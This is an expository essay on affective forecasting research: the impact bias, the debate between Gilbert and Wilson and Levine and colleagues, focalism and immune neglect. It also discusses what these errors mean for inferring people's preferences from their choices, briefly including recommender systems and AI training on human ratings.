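# Errors in predicting feelings and knowing one's own preferences, and what they mean for learning human values from choices

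## What is a preference, and how could it be read from a choice?

Most decisions, including whether to take a job, buy a house or have a child, depend partly on a guess about how life will feel afterwards. Psychologists call this guess an affective forecast, and over several decades they have gathered evidence that these forecasts are often wrong. They have also found that people misremember how past events felt and misjudge the reasons for their own choices.

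These findings matter outside psychology because many institutions treat choices as evidence of what people want. Economists use choices to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Recommender systems, which select videos, posts or products for each user, respond to clicks, and companies train AI models partly on human ratings of the models' answers. If people base their choices on bad predictions of how they will feel, anyone who uses those choices to learn what people want may learn their mistakes too.

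### Preferences, revealed and stated

A preference is a person's ranking of options, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, as in liking coffee better than tea, rather than just liking coffee.

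If a preference is what someone favours all things considered, she may enjoy tea more and still prefer coffee tonight because she has to stay awake. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that economists use "preference" in this inclusive sense. *What Preferences Really Are* (Angner, 2018) rejects that account and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of the kind Hausman wants. But anyone who hopes to infer preferences from behaviour does need one, and the inclusive definition has the advantage of leaving open what people care about.

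A preference need not be about the person's own feelings. People also care about their relatives, justice, traditions and moral ideals, and they choose accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes it hard to tie preferences closely to both choice and welfare. Choices reflect everything a person cares about, whereas her view of her own welfare presumably covers only what concerns herself.

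Nobody can observe a person's ranking of options directly, but one way to infer it is from her choices. A revealed preference is one inferred in this way. The simplest rule is that if someone takes X from a set of options that also contains Y, she ranks X at least as high as Y. Economists have built an elaborate theory on rules of this sort. Such rules cannot be applied where people cannot choose. For example, a lottery ticket-holder may prefer one prize to another, but she never gets to pick between them.

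The other way to learn a person's preferences is to ask her. A preference that an observer infers from her answer is called a stated preference. The observer can treat the answer as one more piece of behaviour, like reaching for an apple, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. Treating it as a report gives it much more authority, which is justified only to the extent that she has that access.

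### Four senses of utility

Economists and psychologists often discuss preferences in terms of utility, and the word has two histories. For Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility meant pleasure and pain. Later economists came to use it for the weight that an outcome carries in decisions, which they infer from choices and then use to explain choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, pulled the two meanings apart and added two more:

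- Decision utility is the weight an option carries in choice, as an observer infers it from what the person chooses.
- Predicted utility is how good or bad a person expects an outcome to feel.
- Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, moment by moment, while the person lives through it.
- Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later says it felt.

Their opening example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The one on the left gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him despite their very different experienced utilities. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the shock did not matter to him.

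Kahneman and colleagues count remembered utility as one measure of experienced utility. Since memory and experience can disagree, it is clearer to keep "experienced utility" for the feeling as it happens. That leaves the problem of how to score an outcome that lasts for months. Their proposal is to add up the momentary feelings over the whole period. If u(t) is the level of feeling at time t, above zero for pleasant and below zero for unpleasant, the total for an episode of length T is

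U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt.

They derive this rule from three conditions. Adding a stretch of neutral feeling does not change the total. Improving any moment never lowers the total. Raising the level of feeling in two episodes by the same amount, for the same length of time, does not change which of the two is better. The rule makes duration count and the order of good and bad moments irrelevant. For two episodes of equal length, comparing totals gives the same result as comparing averages, which is convenient because most studies report averages.

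Kahneman and colleagues state that their analysis applies only where a separate value judgment has already made experienced utility a relevant standard, so accepting it does not commit anyone to the view that pleasure is all that counts. A preference is also distinct from each of the four utilities. Decision utility comes closest, but it summarizes what a person chose, and people sometimes choose against their own ranking.

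### An invented example: two flats

In an invented example, a woman moving to a new city has to choose between a large flat an hour from her work and a small one ten minutes away. She predicts how happy she would be in each, on a scale from 0 to 10, then takes the large one.

| | Large flat | Small flat |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Her forecast of her happiness | 8 | 6 |
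| Average happiness over the following year | 6 | 7 |
| Her decision | takes it | turns it down |

We know the 7 in the table only because the example is invented. She never lives in the small flat, so in real life nobody could record how happy she would have been there. A researcher would have to estimate the figure, perhaps from similar people who took similar flats.

Her forecast was 2 points too high for the large flat and 1 point too low for the small one. For her decision, the size of these errors matters less than the fact that they reverse the ranking. Had she overrated both flats by 2 points, she would have been disappointed in either, but she would still have been happier in the large one, as she predicted.

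### The chain from belief to memory

Before choosing, she forms beliefs about the flats, forecasts how living in each would feel, and weighs those forecasts together with whatever else she cares about. After choosing, she lives with the outcome and later remembers it. An observer who wants to know her preference has to work backwards from the choice, but something can go wrong at every step in this sequence.

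The agent's beliefs may be false. She may have timed the commute on a Sunday, for example, and not know that it takes eighty minutes on weekdays. False beliefs are rarely a problem in a choice between two sweets, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives choosing a university course as an example of a choice that depends on what the person thinks will follow from it. Two people who rank outcomes the same way but have different beliefs about the options may choose differently, and an observer who ignores their beliefs will then conclude that their preferences differ.

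Our flat-hunter can have every fact right and still mispredict her feelings. *Why don't we choose what makes us happy?* (Bownds, 2006) summarises a review by the psychologists Christopher Hsee and Reid Hastie, who trace biased predictions to the difference between a person's state when predicting and her state later. People who are rested or well fed underrate how much that affects their predictions. The flat-hunter might view the large flat on a free Saturday, then have to commute from it on dark Monday mornings. Kahneman and colleagues describe a related mistake, which is to judge a lasting condition by the moment of entering it. They suspect that most people misjudge the lives of paraplegics because they picture the tragedy of becoming paraplegic and let it stand for the years that follow. The flat-hunter might likewise judge life in the large flat by how it would feel to move in, although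 living there would be mostly routine.

Her choice also reflects values other than happiness. She may want a spare room so that her father can stay, space for a piano, or an address that impresses her colleagues. These wishes are not errors, but she can give them the wrong weight by her own standards, and some psychologists think that people regularly do. Hsee and colleagues use the term "lay rationalism" for the tendency to put too little weight on how one expects to feel and too much on payoffs and on qualities expressed as numbers, such as floor area. The observer can make a different error by assuming that she wanted only happiness.

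In the review that Bownds summarises, unhappy choices have two causes. People make biased predictions, and they fail to follow the predictions they have made. She might conclude that the small flat is better for her but sign for the large one because her partner insists. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, list temptation, social pressure and bargaining within families as reasons real choices may differ from preferences. They note that in such situations, asking people may be more informative than watching them choose.

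The outcome she experiences depends partly on luck. If the railway line closes for repairs in her second month, the year will go badly, but that doesn't make her decision a poor one given what she could have known. An observer who sees only one outcome can easily mistake bad luck for bad judgment.

Memory is the last step in the sequence, and the next sequence starts from it. Kahneman and colleagues observe that people can learn from their own experience to maximise only the utility they remember. If her memory of the year gives little weight to some two hundred ordinary journeys and a lot to a splendid New Year's party in the big living room, she will look for another large flat when the lease ends. She may not notice that she was disappointed. *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* reports evidence that people fail to recall their past predictions accurately, and concludes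 that this failure helps forecasting errors to persist. Someone who now believes that she always expected a 6 will see no error to correct. The man with the toasters is an extreme case of the same problem.

### What the observer cannot tell

Whether the large flat was a mistake depends on things the observer does not see, and a little arithmetic shows how much. For simplicity, we can assume that everything she cares about apart from her own happiness can be put on the same scale as her happiness and added to it. Let d be the large flat's advantage over the small one in all those other respects. It is positive if she wants the room for her father, and negative if, say, she wants to avoid long commutes because she thinks they are bad for the climate.

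Her forecasts lead her to rank the large flat higher if (8 − 6) + d > 0, that is, d > −2. Accurate forecasts would lead her to rank it higher only if (6 − 7) + d > 0, that is, d > 1. If d is 3, she would have wanted the large flat even with accurate forecasts, so choosing it was not a mistake, although she is less happy than she could have been. If d is 0, she cared only about happiness, and the wrong forecasts left her one point less happy. If d is −3, even her own forecasts favoured the small flat, so something must have gone wrong between ranking the flats and signing for the large one.

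She makes the same choice in all three cases. If she were asked on the day of the decision which flat she preferred, an honest answer would reveal the case where she acted against her own ranking. It would not distinguish d = 3 from d = 0, because she would base her answer on the same forecasts as her choice. Even a complete record of what she predicted and what she felt would leave d unknown.

This is why a standard that consists only of choices cannot be used to find mistakes in choosing. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, make this point about policies meant to steer people away from common errors. A government needs a measure of how well people are doing to know where such policies would help, and a measure based on the assumption that people's choices are sound cannot be used to detect errors. Using happiness as the standard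 instead has the opposite defect, because it amounts to assuming that d is zero.

There is some evidence that d is often not zero. Benjamin and colleagues asked 2,699 people about hypothetical choices: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One question offered a job at $80,000 a year with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night or a job at $140,000 with about 6. Another, as worded for some of the Denver patients, resembled the choice between the two flats, but the apartments differed in rent instead of space. One was 45 minutes' drive from work and cost about 20 percent of monthly income, and a similar one 10 minutes away cost about 40 percent. Respondents said which option they thought they would choose, which would make them happier or more satisfied with life, or both.

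The two rankings agreed 83 percent of the time on average, and expected happiness or satisfaction was by far the best single predictor of choice. But agreement ranged from well below 50 percent to above 95 percent, depending on the situation and how the question was asked. It was lowest in scenarios that the researchers modelled on what students considered important decisions in their lives. Where the rankings differed, sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain people's choices.

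Bad forecasting cannot easily explain these gaps, because the study compares choices with the respondents' own predictions, not with how things turned out. Many respondents probably chose knowingly to give up some happiness for other things they value, though the choices were hypothetical and lay rationalism could also explain at least part of the gap. A student who picks the boring internship that helps her career may care about the career for its own sake, or she may be giving it too much weight in a way she would regret. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot determine the best way to elicit preferences. More than a decade later, Kimball and Willis's *Utility and Happiness* (2023) still described the relation between felt happiness and utility as unresolved.

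People's forecasts of their feelings are easier to check. A researcher can ask people how they expect to feel after an event, then ask how they feel once it has happened, without determining what else they value.

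## How accurately do people predict what they will feel?

Most studies find that people can tell whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but expect it to affect them more strongly, or for longer, than it does. Psychologists call this overestimation the impact bias. Dozens of studies have reported it, in settings from football matches to medical treatment. Researchers still disagree about how much of it is real error and how much comes from the way studies phrase and present their questions.

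### Breakups, tenure and a lost election

Much of the debate goes back to studies from the 1990s. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) analysed complete questionnaires from 532 of 571 psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin. The students rated how happy they were in general, from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy). The 194 who had never been through the breakup of a close romantic relationship gave an average rating of 5.27, and their predictions of how happy they would be two months after a breakup averaged 3.89. The 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months gave an average rating of 5.42, which is no lower than the average for students who had never been through a breakup.

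Forecasts about starting a relationship were much more accurate. Single students predicted they would report 5.79 six months after finding a partner. Students who had been with someone for six months or less reported 5.91, and those in longer relationships reported 5.71.

These comparisons are between different people, and Gilbert and colleagues warn that this can mislead. Students who would take a breakup worst may cling to their partners and so never have one, while those who take breakups lightly may have more of them. Some of the recently separated students had also presumably ended the relationship themselves, whereas the forecasters may have imagined being left.

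Gilbert and colleagues next studied decisions about tenure, a permanent academic post, because hardly anyone wants to be refused it. They asked 33 assistant professors at the same university how happy they would be at various times after getting or being refused tenure. They compared these forecasts with the happiness reported by 67 former assistant professors who had already been granted or refused tenure, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

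| | Average forecast | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure denied, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Tenure denied, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points to happiness in the first five years. Reported happiness differed by about 0.5 points between those who had recently got tenure and those who had recently been refused it. This difference was not statistically significant, but only seven people in the comparison had recently been refused tenure, so the study cannot show that the decision has no effect on happiness. The forecasts for years six to ten were close to what people reported. This comparison, too, is between different people, and the professors who most dreaded a refusal may have worked hardest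 to avoid one.

To avoid the problem of self-selection, the researchers followed one group of people through an event they could not control. They recruited 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07, but they reported 5.33. Supporters of the winner, George Bush, had predicted 4.90 and reported 4.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample is tiny, and the paper is inconsistent about which group had 10 members and which had 15. But self-selection cannot explain the Richards supporters' error, since the same people made the forecasts and the reports.

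### What did the forecasters think they were predicting?

In all three studies, the forecasters imagined a particular event just before predicting how happy they would be "in general". The people who later reported their happiness answered a question that did not mention the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that many forecasters take the question to mean "How will you feel when you think about this event?" If so, researchers have been comparing a prediction of one thing with a report of another, and would find errors even if every forecast were perfect.

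People's feelings about an event can differ greatly from their feelings in general. In research by Whalen and colleagues, cited by Levine and colleagues, participants recorded their feelings in electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their everyday feelings had not changed, but the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks.

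Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argued that if forecasters fail to realise that in two months they will mostly be thinking about other things, that failure is a real error. It is an example of focalism, the tendency to concentrate on one event and neglect everything else that will be going on. The researchers also ran laboratory studies in which people reported their feelings shortly after bad news, when they could hardly have forgotten it, and found that people had still overestimated how bad they would feel.

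Levine and colleagues reply that focalism means understanding a question but answering it wrongly, and they think many forecasters have misunderstood the question. They tested this during the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, they asked students in California, Texas and Washington, DC to imagine that Barack Obama had won. On a scale from 1 to 9, a random half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and the rest predicted how happy they would feel about Obama's election. One to three days after the vote, the researchers again split the students at random, asking some how happy they felt in general and others how happy they felt about the result. The analysis covers the 394 students who favoured either Obama or his opponent, John McCain.

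Students made almost the same forecasts whether they were asked about their happiness in general or their happiness about the election result. Obama supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50, and McCain supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. But the wording made a large difference to what they reported afterwards. Students who reported their feelings in general were less affected than they had predicted, especially the McCain supporters. Among those who reported their feelings about the result, McCain supporters were about as unhappy as they had expected to be, and Obama supporters were slightly happier than they had expected.

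The near-identical forecasts suggest that the students thought the two questions meant the same thing. To check, Levine and colleagues asked 99 other students to predict how happy they would feel in general just after their candidate had won the next election. They then asked the students how they had understood the question. Three quarters said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when the result came to mind, and a quarter how they would feel for most of the day. Those who misread the question in the first way predicted more happiness than the others, 7.74 against 7.04. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the option describing this misreading repeated more words from the original question, which may have led some students to choose it.

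If misreading is part of the problem, a clearer question should reduce the error. The researchers tested this with students about to sit a midterm exam. One group predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after a disappointing grade. The other group made the same prediction after first answering how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students in both groups later got lower grades than they had expected.

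Among these disappointed students, those who answered only the usual question had predicted 4.42 out of 9 and reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Those who answered the extra questions had predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63. So clarifying the question removed about two thirds of the bias. The disappointed students' predictions of how they would feel about the grade itself were very close to what they later reported (4.34 predicted, 4.04 reported).

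### The size of the bias across 84 studies

Levine and colleagues then combined the results of 84 studies with 9,870 participants. The studies used many different rating scales, so they converted each result into a standard measure called Hedges's g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average forecast and the average report, s is the standard deviation (how widely individual answers spread around their average), and J is a correction, slightly below 1, for small samples. The sign is set so that a positive g means people overestimated the event's effect. In the breakup study, the two averages are 1.53 points apart and the standard deviation is about 1.5, so g is about 1. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

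The overall g was 0.55. It varied a good deal with what the participants reported and when they reported it.

| What people reported | When | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | After a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| Feelings in general | Immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| Feelings about the event | After a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| Feelings about the event | Immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

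The bias is by far the largest under the standard procedure (first row). Levine and colleagues conclude that people predict fairly accurately how they will feel while they are thinking about an event, even some time after it. The evidence about these later feelings is weak. The estimate of 0.37 comes from only seven studies, and although it does not differ significantly from zero, a true value of 0.74 would fit those studies as well as zero would.

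One entry in Levine and colleagues' list of results also looks wrong. The list gives a g of −0.10 for the 1998 study of student romances, which matches the forecasts about starting a relationship but seems to leave out those about breakups. Including the breakups would make the figure in the first row slightly larger, so the omission does not help their argument. But it does show how much a summary of this kind depends on decisions about single studies.

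### The reply and the rejoinder

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), two of the psychologists who conducted the 1998 studies, criticized those decisions in *The impact bias is alive and well*. They argue that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its claim, used a faulty classification, merged conditions that were meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. They also think the experiments are open to other explanations. In their view, correcting these errors leaves no support for the claim that people predict the initial intensity of their feelings well.

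In *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) defended their choices and reported how Wilson and Gilbert's corrections would change the figures. For feelings about an event reported after a delay, g would rise from 0.37 to 0.53, because Wilson and Gilbert drop the conditions in which experimenters tried to reduce the bias. For feelings about an event reported immediately, g would rise from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most contested studies.

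A study of students' spring holidays shows how the two sides could read the same data so differently. Suppose students expect both more pleasure and more annoyance from a holiday than they later feel. If a holiday counts simply as a good event, expecting too much annoyance counts as underestimating how good it will be, which cancels out the overestimate of pleasure. Wilson and Gilbert treated the holiday as a good event for pleasant feelings and a bad one for unpleasant feelings, so both errors count as overestimates. Their approach is sensible for this study, but Levine and colleagues object that Wilson and Gilbert did not apply the same rule to any other event in the analysis, although many events arouse mixed feelings.

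The two sides also disagreed about what counts as "immediately". In one of the 1998 studies, participants read a newspaper story about a child's death, answered two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and then said how they felt. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call this a delay. Levine and colleagues ran a similar study to test whether such a short interruption matters. Forecasters read a summary and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full story, averaging 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Among other people who read the full story, those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, not significantly different from the forecast. Those who first answered the questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

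This experiment provides evidence for both sides. It supports Levine and colleagues' decision to treat even a brief interruption as a delay, but it also shows that participants' distress faded within minutes. Forecasters who were asked how they would feel just after reading had no reason to mention that. Anyone who used such a forecast to decide whether to read the story would overestimate the overall distress, unless they also foresaw how quickly it would fade.

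Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that the two extra questions in the exam study reduced focalism by widening the students' attention beyond the grade, rather than clearing up a misunderstanding. Levine and colleagues reply that both questions were about the grade, and that students who saw them did not expect to think about it any less. In another experiment they describe, people predicted their reaction to a fatal accident at a space station. Those who expected to think about the accident a lot tended to make more extreme forecasts. Misreading the question was also independently associated with more extreme forecasts.

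The meta-analysis has only seven studies in each of the disputed rows, too few to settle how well people predict their feelings about an event. The election and exam experiments are better evidence about wording, because they vary the question while keeping the event the same. They are strong evidence that the standard procedure exaggerates the bias, but they do not show that the procedure creates it, and Levine and colleagues do not claim that it does. Even after Levine and colleagues made all of Wilson and Gilbert's corrections that they were willing to adopt, the standard procedure still gave larger errors than questions about the event.

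### Right on average, wrong about individuals

The figures so far measure absolute error, the distance between forecasts and reports. Relative accuracy depends on whether the people who expect to feel best are the ones who do. If three students forecast 3, 5 and 7 and later report 1, 3 and 5, every forecast is 2 points too high, but the forecasts rank the students correctly, and the correlation between forecast and report is 1.

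A 2012 meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling found that forecasts look more accurate by the relative standard than by the absolute one. Even so, the average correlation between predicted and actual feelings was only 0.28 across 16 studies, according to Levine and colleagues. Forecasts therefore accounted for about 8 percent (0.28 squared) of the variation in how people later felt.

Forecasts can also be accurate on average but poor for individuals. In the exam study, the average forecast of feelings about a disappointing grade was 0.3 points from the average report. But across all the students who made forecasts about their grades, the correlation between forecast and reported feelings was 0.31. Levine and colleagues suggest this was partly because a "lower grade than expected" could mean anything from a near miss to a failed exam.

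In the election study, the correlation between predicted and actual feelings about the result was 0.89, but this figure combines Obama and McCain supporters. Students needed little self-knowledge to predict that they would be pleased if their candidate won and displeased if he lost, and that alone would produce a high correlation.

Someone making a choice needs a somewhat different kind of accuracy from either of these. The woman choosing between two flats has to predict which one will make her happier, and knowing that she will be happier than other tenants does not help her much.

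### Forecasts after six life events in Germany

Most of the studies above followed students for days or weeks. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large annual survey, allows a much longer test. Each year from 1991 to 2004, participants rated how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years, on an eleven-point scale. Neither question mentions a particular event, so the survey avoids drawing attention to one, which Levine and colleagues criticise.

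Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, used over 180,000 yearly responses to study forecasts around six events: widowhood, unemployment, disability, marriage, separation and divorce. They compared each person's forecast in the first interview after the event with the satisfaction that person reported five years later. To isolate the error linked to the event, they adjusted statistically for some people being habitually too hopeful or too gloomy, and for young people tending to expect too much and older people too little.

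The prediction error was largest among people who had recently lost a husband or wife, who underestimated how satisfied they would be five years later by 0.634 points on average. People who had recently become unemployed or disabled were also too pessimistic, while newly married people were too optimistic. For separation and divorce, the estimates depended on the sample and gave no support for a systematic error in either direction.

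So people can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about how they will feel. The pattern for the first four events fits the explanation that people underestimate how much they will get used to a change, whether good or bad. But widowed people might also be too pessimistic because they underestimate their chances of finding a new partner. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore looked separately at people who were still widowed, or still disabled, five years later. These people's errors were in the same direction and of similar size, so wrong guesses about future circumstances cannot be the whole explanation. For unemployment, they also looked at people who lost their jobs because a plant closed, and found evidence against the possibility that unusually pessimistic people are just more likely to lose their jobs.

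The study has limits. People made their forecasts after the event, so the study shows how well they predict recovery from a loss, not how well they would have predicted the loss's effect on them beforehand. Life satisfaction is a judgment about one's life as a whole, which differs from experienced utility. People may also use the scale differently after a bereavement, so that a 7 no longer means what it did. And a new widow may be uncomfortable telling an interviewer that she expects to be more satisfied in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer discuss these possibilities and try to test some of them.

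The error they estimate for widowhood is also small compared with the breakup result. It is 0.634 points, about 6 percent of the length of an eleven-point scale, while the students' error was 1.53 points, about a quarter of the length of theirs. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but the largest errors in this field do not come from the most serious events.

Studies from the early 2020s also had mixed results. Most found that people overestimated unpleasant feelings, but for pleasant feelings, underestimates were about as common as overestimates. Some of this inconsistency is only apparent, because a voter who underestimates how cheerful she will be after her candidate loses is still overestimating how much the defeat will affect her.

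People also sometimes underestimate how strongly they will feel. Levine and colleagues mention research in which widows and widowers underestimated the grief they would feel around the anniversary of their spouse's death. A widow could therefore be too pessimistic about her life in five years and still underestimate her grief on an anniversary.

### What survives the dispute

Both sides agree that people tend to overestimate how much an event will change their general feelings. They disagree about how well people predict their feelings while they are thinking about the event, and about how much the usual method inflates the bias. Whether the overestimate is a serious error depends on what the prediction is used for.

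Levine and colleagues argue that people often need accurate predictions of intense feelings to make good decisions. When people choose whether to go to a concert or see a dentist, they mostly care about how they will feel during the experience and when they look back on it. Levine and colleagues add that parents who have lost a child may feel much as they did before in ordinary moments, but nobody would take that as a reason to let their other children play in traffic.

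This is convincing for a concert, which holds the listener's attention while it lasts, but less so for a flat or a job. To predict her experienced utility over a year, the flat-hunter needs to know how she will feel on the evenings when she is not thinking about the flat. She could correctly predict how much she will enjoy looking round her large living room and still be wrong about the year, because she expects to notice the room far more often than she will.

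A large error in predicting feelings need not lead to a bad choice. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of this research, describes a study of kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. A year after the transplant, they reported a gain of about 15. They had overestimated the benefit by two thirds, but if their reports are right, the transplant still left them better off.

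The review's other example from kidney disease is more worrying. On a scale from −2 to +2, patients on dialysis, a treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys fail, reported an average mood of 0.7, and healthy people reported 0.8. The healthy people predicted that their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients, and the patients predicted that theirs would be 1.2 if they were healthy. Both groups were right that health is better, but the healthy people expected a difference of 1.2 points and the patients expected 0.5, while the observed difference was 0.1. Because the comparison is between different people, it cannot show exactly what any one of them would have felt. But someone weighing dialysis against another treatment, or against what it would take to avoid it, could easily choose wrongly by relying on forecasts like these.

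## Why do predictions of feeling go wrong, and can they be improved?

People usually predict how an event will make them feel by imagining it and noticing how they react. Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Why the brain talks to itself*, treat these small advance reactions as the basis of affective forecasts. The method works well enough to predict that a party will feel better than a funeral. It fails when the imagined event differs from the real one, or when the person changes between imagining the event and experiencing it.

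Some errors have simple causes. People may imagine a different event from the one that happens. Gilbert and colleagues point out that "going blind" can mean slowly losing one's sight to a congenital defect or losing it suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. People may also exaggerate to motivate themselves, as when a student gets herself to skip a party and study by telling herself that failing algebra would ruin her life. Psychologists have studied three other sources of error more closely, focalism, immune neglect and projection bias, which do not all bias forecasts in the same direction.

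### Forgetting the rest of the week

A football fan prone to focalism pictures her team winning on Saturday but not the essay due on Monday. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) reasoned in *Focalism* that if this makes people's forecasts of their feelings too extreme, reminding them of other events, such as the essay, should make the forecasts milder.

A month or two before the University of Virginia played Virginia Tech, researchers asked 88 fans at the two universities to predict their general happiness after a win and after a loss. About half first completed a seemingly unrelated questionnaire about a day shortly after the game. They estimated how long they would spend on ten activities, such as going to class and eating meals, then wrote down what they expected to be doing during each hour of that day. Compared with the other fans, they predicted that the result would affect their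 happiness less over the next three days and that they would think about it less. The two groups' predictions for the hours just after the game did not differ significantly.

To see whether milder forecasts were also more accurate, the researchers followed 27 Virginia fans through a later game, which Virginia won. The figures below are for the day after the game and show changes from each fan's earlier happiness, on a scale from 1 to 9.

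| | Predicted change | Reported change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the diary exercise | +1.43 | −0.14 | 1.57 |
| With the diary exercise | +0.08 | −0.54 | 0.62 |

The exercise seems to have removed more than half of the error, but 27 people are too few to be sure. The difference between the two errors was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10). The diary group also started out happier (7.46 against 6.71), which left them less room on the scale to predict a rise.

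A separate study gives better evidence that fans overestimate how much they will think about football. On Mondays and Tuesdays, students wrote down what had been most on their minds that day, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned Saturday's game.

Thinking about a busy week could make people's forecasts less extreme because they expect to be distracted, or because they expect other pleasures and annoyances to cancel out the feeling. Wilson and colleagues tested this by asking 73 students to imagine a collision in space that killed several astronauts. Listing only neutral activities, such as cooking, moderated their forecasts about as much as listing a mixture of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral ones. Neutral activities are unlikely to cancel out grief, so the result favours the distraction explanation.

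The diary might also have cleared up the misunderstanding of "general happiness" that Levine and colleagues later stressed. Wilson and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by asking students how often they would be in good and bad moods after another game, but still found an overestimate.

Focalism makes people overestimate the effects of good and bad events alike. It cannot explain why they sometimes underestimate them.

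### Explaining away bad news

People who suffer a setback tend to find reasons why it was not their fault, or not so bad after all. Gilbert and colleagues call these defences the psychological immune system. People mostly do not notice these defences at work, so they fail to allow for them when predicting their feelings, an error the researchers call immune neglect. If this explanation is right, making a setback easier to explain away should affect how people feel but not how they expect to feel.

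They tested this by staging a job rejection. Ninety-one women at the University of Texas applied for a $25 job trying out products and answered 15 questions into a microphone. Half believed a single business student would decide based on answers to questions with little relevance to the job. The others believed three business students would hear answers to clearly relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three independently judged her unfit. Some of the women predicted how they would feel if rejected, and then all of them received a rejection letter.

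The table shows results for the 39 women who made forecasts and whose data the researchers analysed. The figures are changes in happiness since arrival, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Predicted, at once | Felt, at once | Predicted, after 10 minutes | Felt, after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair decision | −2.11 | −0.68 | −2.00 | −1.26 |
| Unfair decision | −2.10 | −0.40 | −1.90 | 0.00 |

The women expected to feel equally bad whether the rejection was fair or unfair. But ten minutes afterward, those rejected unfairly had returned to their initial happiness, while those rejected fairly were still 1.26 points below theirs. The 39 women who made no forecasts showed a similar but smaller difference after ten minutes, so making a forecast does not seem to have caused the difference.

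However, immune neglect cannot easily account for the whole error. Immediately after the letter, the women were already less unhappy than they had predicted, by at least 1.4 points, though they had had little time to explain anything away. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. Among the women who made forecasts, the gap between fair and unfair rejections after ten minutes was significant (p = 0.018), but the test of whether feelings and forecasts followed different patterns over time was not (p = 0.18).

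In another experiment, students learned that they had a "mundane" personality type, according to either a computer program or two experienced clinicians. Among students with a high opinion of themselves, happiness five minutes later averaged 5.31 out of 7 for those classified by the program and 3.80 for those classified by the clinicians. Similar students had predicted an average of 3.40 for the program and 4.36 for the clinicians. So students coped better than expected with the program's classification, which they could dismiss, and if anything worse than expected with the clinicians', which they couldn't. Some of these averages come from only five people, but they suggest that whether people overestimate the pain of bad news depends on whether they can explain it away.

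People have no reason to defend themselves against good news, so immune neglect should bias only their predictions about bad events. Across their studies of romance, tenure and the Texas election, Gilbert and colleagues found a correlation-type effect size of about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones. They acknowledge that the difference may be partly because the bad events were more powerful. Immune neglect cannot explain why newly married Germans were too optimistic about their future satisfaction.

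A related process may affect reactions to good events. *Affective Forecasting: Knowing What to Want* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes an experiment in which students in a library unexpectedly received a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, they were in a better mood if the text on the card made the gift hard to explain. Other students predicted the opposite. Wilson and Gilbert argue that explaining an event makes it seem ordinary, so the pleasure of a surprise fades sooner than people expect.

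### Wanting a way out

Immune neglect can also lead people to choose options they will like less. Someone who can return a sweater has a reason to keep looking for faults in it, while someone who can't has a reason to find virtues. People who don't foresee this will see only the advantages of being able to return it.

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested the idea with a photography course at Harvard. Each student printed two personally meaningful photographs, kept one and gave up the other. Some knew that they could swap the prints over the next few days, while others knew that their choice was final. A few days later, the students whose choice was final had come to prefer the print they kept more strongly than the students who could swap did. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, expected that the chance to swap would make no difference.

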